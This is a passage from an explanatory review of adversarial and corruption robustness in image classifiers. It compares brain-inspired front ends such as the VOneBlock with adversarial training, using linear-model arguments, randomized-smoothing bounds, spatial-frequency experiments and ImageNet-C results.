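Suppose a front end adds 30% to the cost of a prediction, about the middle of the range for the VOneBlock. The comparison is with ten-step adversarial training of the same base network, under these assumptions:

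- both networks train for 70 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, so each processes about 90 million;
- the front end is fixed, so it adds only 0.3 units to each training picture;
- developers train each network once, and computation costs the same in training and in use.

For each training picture, the front end saves 23 − 3.3 = 19.7 units. Each prediction then costs an extra 0.3, so the number of predictions that uses up the saving is

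90 million × 19.7 / 0.3 ≈ 5.9 billion

A camera that classifies 30 pictures a second would take about six years to reach that number, while a thousand such cameras would take a little over two days. The front end therefore uses less total compute for a research project or a small product, and adversarial training uses less for a service with very heavy use.

The answer changes greatly with the front end and the type of adversarial training:

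| Front end | Against a ten-step attack | Against a one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 30% to a prediction | 5.9 billion | 510 million |
| Adds 150% (VOneBlock with zero-filled filters) | 1.1 billion | 30 million |
| Adds 400% (R-Blur with five preset points) | 450 million | 45 million |

The last row ignores the cost of blurring and counts only one view per picture in training.

These figures compare only computation. At 4/255, the VOneBlock gives almost no protection, so it can't replace adversarial training even though it takes less computation to train. Developers who train many versions before choosing one save more with a front end, since the saving applies to every run. But someone who downloads an adversarially trained network has no training to do, so the front end uses more computation from the first prediction.

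## Why adversarial gains fade at large budgets while corruption gains remain

VOneResNet50 and Piper and colleagues' EVNet are far more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 under L∞ attacks at 1/255, but at 4/255 they do almost as badly as it does. Both are still slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on ImageNet-C, even though its fog, noise and blur often change a picture far more than either attack does.

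The average gain on corruptions is only 1 to 3 points, and both networks lose accuracy on weather corruptions. An explanation has to account for these results as well as the large adversarial gain that disappears between budgets of 1/255 and 4/255.

### A linear illustration

A linear model produces much of this pattern, though it is only an illustration because real networks are not linear. The model multiplies each of the d numbers in an image by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and chooses between two categories by the sign of the score. The weights differ only in sign, and ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector w.

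Random noise with standard deviation σ pushes some products up and others down, and most of the pushes cancel. The score typically shifts by σ‖w‖₂. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε moves every number in the direction that hurts, so nothing cancels and the score shifts by

ε‖w‖₁ = ε√d‖w‖₂

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For an ImageNet picture, √d is about 388. A budget of 4/255 therefore shifts the score by 6.1‖w‖₂. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18, or 46 brightness levels, shifts it by only 0.18‖w‖₂. The noise changes a typical number more than 11 times as much as the attack does, but the attack moves the score 34 times as far.

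The model makes a mistake when the shift is larger than the picture's margin, which is how far its score is from zero. Suppose that the model labels every clean picture correctly and that the margins are spread evenly between 0 and ‖w‖₂. Now suppose a defense makes the model four times less sensitive, roughly what Dapello and colleagues measured for VOneResNet50. Every shift becomes a quarter as large, while the margins stay the same. (Dividing all the weights by four would achieve nothing, because the margins would shrink too.)

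| Change to the picture | Shift, in units of ‖w‖₂ | Accuracy | Shift with the defense | Accuracy with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.18 | 0.18 | 93% | 0.045 | 98% |
| L∞ attack, 1/1020 | 0.38 | 62% | 0.10 | 90% |
| L∞ attack, 1/255 | 1.5 | 0% | 0.38 | 62% |
| L∞ attack, 4/255 | 6.1 | 0% | 1.5 | 0% |
| L∞ attack, 16/255 | 24 | 0% | 6.1 | 0% |

The same fourfold reduction in sensitivity raises accuracy by 5 points on noisy images and by 62 points against attacks of size 1/255, but does not raise it at 4/255. Reaching 62% accuracy at 4/255 would require a model 16 times less sensitive than the undefended one. The gain on noisy images is small because the undefended model already classifies most of them correctly.

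Equal weights are the best case for an L∞ attacker. If only a tenth of the weights mattered, an attack of size 4/255 would shift the score by 1.9‖w‖₂, and the fourfold improvement would keep about half the images correctly classified. But such a model would also keep about half its accuracy at 1/255 without any defense, whereas a real ResNet-50 keeps almost none. In this respect, real networks are closer to the equal-weight model.

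### How far real networks follow the linear model

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the geometry on trained networks. For a linear model, the L2 distance from a picture to the nearest mistake depends only on how often the model fails in noise:

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the error rate on noisy copies of the picture and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. A linear model that fails on 1% of copies with noise of 0.1 has a mistake at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original, so the nearest mistake is more than 20 times closer than the noise.

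For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest mistake. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most pictures were close to the linear prediction. Training on noisy pictures and adversarial training both increased the network's noise tolerance and the distance to the nearest mistake, but noise training improved tolerance more and adversarial training improved distance more. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was the furthest from the linear prediction, with mistakes farther away than its errors in noise would suggest.

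The formula also shows why accuracy in noise is a poor guide to robustness at large budgets. Take a linear model with equal weights that can only just withstand a given attack on one ImageNet-sized picture. In noise of 0.18, it would fail on

- 1.7% of noisy copies if it can withstand 1/1020;
- about one copy in 10¹⁷ if it can withstand 1/255;
- about one copy in 10²⁵⁰ if it can withstand 4/255.

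No test with random noise could distinguish the last two. A defense can remove nearly all the errors that such a test can detect and still be far from withstanding adversarial attacks at 4/255.

Real networks don't follow the formula that far. The 2019 adversarially trained checkpoint is much more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50 to attacks at 4/255, but 6 points less accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise. This combination would be impossible in a linear model, but a nonlinear network can behave differently at different distances from the original picture. Noise of 0.18 moves an ImageNet picture an L2 distance of about 70, while an attack at 4/255 moves it at most 6.1, and adversarial training controls the network's behavior only within the smaller distance.

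### What noise can guarantee

Noise was the main source of robustness in both VOneNet and R-Blur, and randomized smoothing can be used to calculate how much protection noise guarantees. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the bound that Shah and Raj later used to certify R-Blur. If the most common label over noisy copies of an input has probability p, then no change to the input with an L2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter that label.

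The proof fixes a perturbation δ and asks which classifier would do worst on the perturbed picture, out of all those that give the right label with probability p on the original. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Under noise, it labels the perturbed picture correctly with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well. The linear model is therefore the worst case allowed by a given accuracy in noise, and the bound is exact for it.

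An L∞ budget of ε permits perturbations with an L2 length of up to ε√d, which can be compared with the bound. The table compares these lengths with Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. It also gives the noise needed to certify each length with 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the settings of Shah and Raj's test. Even if all the copies receive the same label, such a test can establish only that p is at least 0.99993, so the certified radius can't exceed 3.8σ.

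| L∞ budget | Largest L2 length | Least noise needed (σ) | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 | 0.38 | 0.10 | at least 49% |
| 1/255 | 1.5 | 0.40 | between 19% and 37% |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 1.6 | at most 12% |

A picture is still easy to recognize with noise of 0.10, but noise of 1.6 is larger than the whole range from black to white and would hide it. Accuracy on clean pictures falls well before noise reaches that level. Cohen and colleagues' networks scored 67% on clean pictures when smoothed with noise of 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0.

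The bound is a lower limit, so a noisy network may withstand much larger perturbations than the bound guarantees. It covers every L2 perturbation of a given length, while an L∞ attacker can use only some of them. It also assumes a majority vote over many runs with noise added to the input, whereas the VOneBlock adds its noise after its filters. If that noise had constant size and the filters could lengthen a perturbation by at most a factor K, the guaranteed radius at the input would be σΦ⁻¹(p)/K. But VOneNet's noise grows with the response, so this formula holds only roughly.

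A 2021 study of neural geometry by Dapello and colleagues provides more direct evidence about the VOneBlock. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the block's noisy responses to a clean picture from those to attacked versions of it, using ten pictures with 5,000 samples each. Under weak attacks, the two sets of responses overlapped heavily, which leaves little difference between them to cause errors in later layers. As the attack budget grew, the sets separated and the network's accuracy fell.

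More noise would hide larger perturbations, but also the differences between categories. In the team's CIFAR-10 tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack rose at first and then fell. They found a similar optimum in a speech-recognition network with noise added after a simulated inner ear. Noise can therefore extend the adversarial gains to somewhat larger budgets, but only until it starts to destroy the signal.

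### Why only adversarial training targets a chosen budget

In the linear model, the worst attack reduces a picture's margin m to

m − ε‖w‖₁

Adversarial training computes its loss from this reduced margin, so a weight is worth keeping only if it adds more to the margins than it lets the attacker subtract. A larger ε lets the attacker subtract more through the same weight, so the weight must add more to be worth keeping. Training therefore adapts the weights to the budget the trainer chooses.

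Training with noise also favors larger margins, but the shift in score it guards against is about σ‖w‖₂. With equal weights, noise of 0.18 shifts the score as much as an attack of 0.12 brightness levels, about half the smallest budget in the 2020 comparison. The VOneBlock's noise is much larger relative to its responses, which may be why its protection extends to 1/255. Still, its designers set the noise to match monkey neurons and did not use an attack budget in any part of the design.

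An attacker can also compute gradients through a fixed filter. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes each picture as a sum of waves of light and dark, from broad ones (low spatial frequencies) to fine ones (high spatial frequencies). One of the paper's ImageNet networks had a fixed front end that let through only the lowest frequencies, about 4% of the total. Such a filter removes about 96% of the energy of random noise, which is spread evenly over all frequencies, but an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the 4% that gets through.

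Attackers can exploit low-frequency changes because networks are sensitive to them. Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to test images and found that ordinary networks were fragile at every frequency except the very lowest. On ImageNet, some waves with an L2 norm of 15.7 could cut accuracy to below 30% without using gradients. The researchers concluded that methods that discard fine detail, such as JPEG compression, should not be expected to stop a worst-case attack.

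They also found that PGD perturbations against an adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low frequencies, while those against an ordinary network were spread across all frequencies. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to changes in fine detail, so the attack changes coarser features instead.

### The low-frequency hypothesis

A more optimistic theory is that robust vision depends on which spatial frequencies a network uses. Low frequencies carry the broad layout of a scene, and high frequencies carry texture. If brain-inspired networks were robust because they relied on low frequencies, designers could target that preference directly and perhaps extend the adversarial gains to larger budgets.

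The theory has some support. In 2023, Li and colleagues, whose team included researchers from the mouse study, found that robust networks, including those matched to brain recordings, rely mainly on low frequencies. They also reported that a fixed blurring layer at the front of a network made it more robust.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which spatial frequencies people and networks use. They added noise to gray, low-contrast pictures, one narrow frequency band at a time, and recorded how much noise it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. If noise in a band greatly reduces accuracy, the observer must be relying on that band.

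The 14 people in the study relied on a single band of frequencies in the middle of the range, at about 28 to 56 cycles across the picture. This band is one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The 76 networks used bands 2.3 to 6 octaves wide. More adversarial training made the band wider, so the networks became less like people in this respect as they became more robust to attack. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrower bands might make networks more robust still, but did not train a network to test this.

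*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* tested both ideas, starting with the ResNet-18s that Shao and colleagues had matched to human brain scans. To see which frequencies a network relied on, the team attacked it at 4/255 and measured the frequencies in the successful perturbations. They then compared the change in each band with the network's gain in robustness:

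| Cycles across the picture | Correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

These correlations seem to support both theories, but they come from only ten networks of the same design. The team therefore trained new ResNet-18s to rely on particular frequency bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they kept the chosen band intact and randomly shifted the waves at all other frequencies, which destroys the shapes those frequencies carry but leaves each frequency's strength unchanged. They trained five copies of each network on 50 ImageNet categories and attacked them with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

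Networks trained to prefer the human band were less robust than the baseline, and strengthening the preference reduced robustness further. Favoring both the human band and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness. Favoring low frequencies alone improved robustness modestly at most, although it changed the frequencies the network used far more than matching it to brain scans had. If low frequencies were the main cause of the brain-matched networks' robustness, this larger change should have improved robustness at least as much as brain matching did.

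The conference abstract *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that the frequency preferences did not improve robustness at all. The full paper's more cautious wording fits its results better, because although its simpler experiments with filtered pictures showed no gain, some networks trained on scrambled pictures became slightly more robust.

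The experiment changed only the training pictures, so it does not rule out a benefit from building a preference for low frequencies into the network. Li and colleagues' blurring layer built it in, but the layer also changes the gradients that a white-box attack follows, which makes its benefit harder to interpret. On present evidence, the preference mostly accompanies robustness rather than causing it, and strengthening the preference would do little to help a network withstand attacks of size 4/255.

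### Why fog and low contrast get worse

Frequencies explain the results on corruptions better than they explain resistance to attack. Yin and colleagues measured how each corruption changes the frequencies in a picture. Random noise has much more high-frequency content than natural pictures do, and many kinds of blur remove fine detail. Fog and low contrast mainly alter the low frequencies. A network that learns to ignore fine detail should therefore improve on noise and blur but get worse on fog and low contrast, which damage the low frequencies it now relies on.

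The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three ImageNet networks that Yin and colleagues compared with an ordinary ResNet-50. One has the low-pass front end described above, another was trained on images with Gaussian noise, and the third was trained with AutoAugment, a mixture of image changes that its developers had tuned for clean accuracy. The last column repeats the VOneBlock's changes from the 2020 comparison.

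| Test | Low-pass front end | Noise training | AutoAugment | VOneBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +4.1 | +24.6 | +13.1 | +5.0 |
| Glass blur | +18.1 | +10.3 | +8.9 | +9.6 |
| Defocus blur | +7.8 | +2.7 | +3.9 | −1.0 |
| Pixelation | +9.6 | +3.5 | +9.9 | +16.3 |
| JPEG compression | −9.4 | +3.7 | +2.6 | +5.9 |
| Brightness | −7.6 | −2.9 | +4.3 | −4.4 |
| Low contrast | −9.8 | −8.7 | +12.1 | −10.3 |
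| Fog | −16.8 | −9.8 | +8.2 | −13.5 |
| Average over all types tested | +1.5 | +6.5 | +7.8 | +1.2 |
| Clean pictures | −5.4 | −2.0 | +1.0 | −3.9 |

The VOneBlock helps and hurts on the same corruption types in the table as noise training does, except for a small loss on defocus blur. This agrees with the ablation tests, in which removing the VOneBlock's noise recovered most of its losses on fog and low contrast. In Yin and colleagues' tests, a filter that removed some of the lowest frequencies had the opposite effect. It raised accuracy by 7.4 points on fog and 4.6 on low contrast, and lowered it by 5.1 on Gaussian noise and 7.3 on glass blur.

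The sizes in the last column are not directly comparable with the others. Yin and colleagues applied 12 of the 15 corruptions to the pictures in memory, while the public ImageNet-C files are also JPEG-compressed. Ford and colleagues found that the compression makes a surprisingly large difference. Noise training raised an Inception network's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when the noise was added in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the public files. Dapello and colleagues seem to have used the public files in their 2020 comparison, because the ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 29.6% on Gaussian noise there, against 44.9% in Yin and colleagues' test. If so, their test may understate how much the VOneBlock helps with uncompressed noisy pictures.

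Even with this allowance, data augmentation handles ordinary corruptions better. AutoAugment improves every type in the table, including fog and low contrast, and also raises clean accuracy. In the 2020 comparison, the noise-augmented ResNet-50 easily beat VOneResNet50 on the same test. The likely reason, given in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022), is that mixtures that change low, middle and high frequencies avoid the trade-off of training on one kind of change.

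Yin and colleagues themselves found a limit to the frequency account. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog. Its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, when it should have risen if frequencies were all that mattered. The team suggests that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but not low ones, because natural images carry most of their content in low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to fog and low contrast as harder to achieve than robustness to noise.

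### Noise shaped to fit a particular change

VOneNet draws its noise independently for each channel. Real neurons often vary together, and Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, asked whether noise with such correlations protects a network better. They mostly used a small network with three convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST's small pictures of clothing. The method has four steps:

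1. Train the network normally.
2. Run clean and altered versions of the training pictures through it, and record how the alteration changes the activity of the second layer.
3. Add random noise to that layer with the same pattern of variation, so that the noise is largest in the directions in which the alteration moves the activity most.
4. Freeze the layers up to that point and retrain the later ones on clean pictures.

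The retrained layers learn to ignore those directions. The table compares this shaped noise with two simpler kinds that have the same total variance. Equal noise is the same size in every unit. Independent noise varies in size from unit to unit but is uncorrelated between units, which makes it the closest of the three to VOneNet's noise.

| Change to the picture | No noise | Equal noise | Independent noise | Shaped noise |
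|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, L∞ budget of 0.16 | 0% | 4% | 8% | 33% |
| Gaussian noise | 59% | 62% | 70% | 82% |
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 29% | 64% |
| Brightness | 57% | 44% | 61% | 84% |
| Low contrast | 23% | 16% | 18% | 49% |
| Elastic distortion | 79% | 79% | 79% | 77% |

Independent noise repeats part of VOneNet's pattern. It clearly helps on noisy pictures, makes no difference on motion blur and hurts on low contrast. Shaped noise does much better on nearly everything, but in each row the noise was fitted to the same change used in the test. Noise fitted to one ordinary change rarely helped with another unless the two were closely related, such as Gaussian noise and random black and white pixels. Noise fitted to motion blur, for instance, gave little or no protection against other kinds of damage. This may be one reason why a single fixed source of noise, as in VOneNet, brings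 only a small average gain over 15 types of corruption.

Noise fitted to one white-box attack worked about equally well against the others, and noise fitted to plain Gaussian noise was nearly as good. The best noise variance for white-box attacks of medium or high strength was about four times that for motion blur, so a designer who uses one noise level for both has to compromise. The larger variance also reduced accuracy on clean pictures more.

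The budgets in this study are much larger than 4/255, but they apply to pictures of only 784 numbers. In the linear model, a budget of 0.1 on such a picture shifts the score by 0.1 × √784 × ‖w‖₂ = 2.8‖w‖₂, less than half as much as 4/255 on an ImageNet picture. Under PGD at that budget, the network with shaped noise had 57% accuracy and an adversarially trained one had 74%. An attack that averaged gradients over many noisy runs would probably widen the gap.
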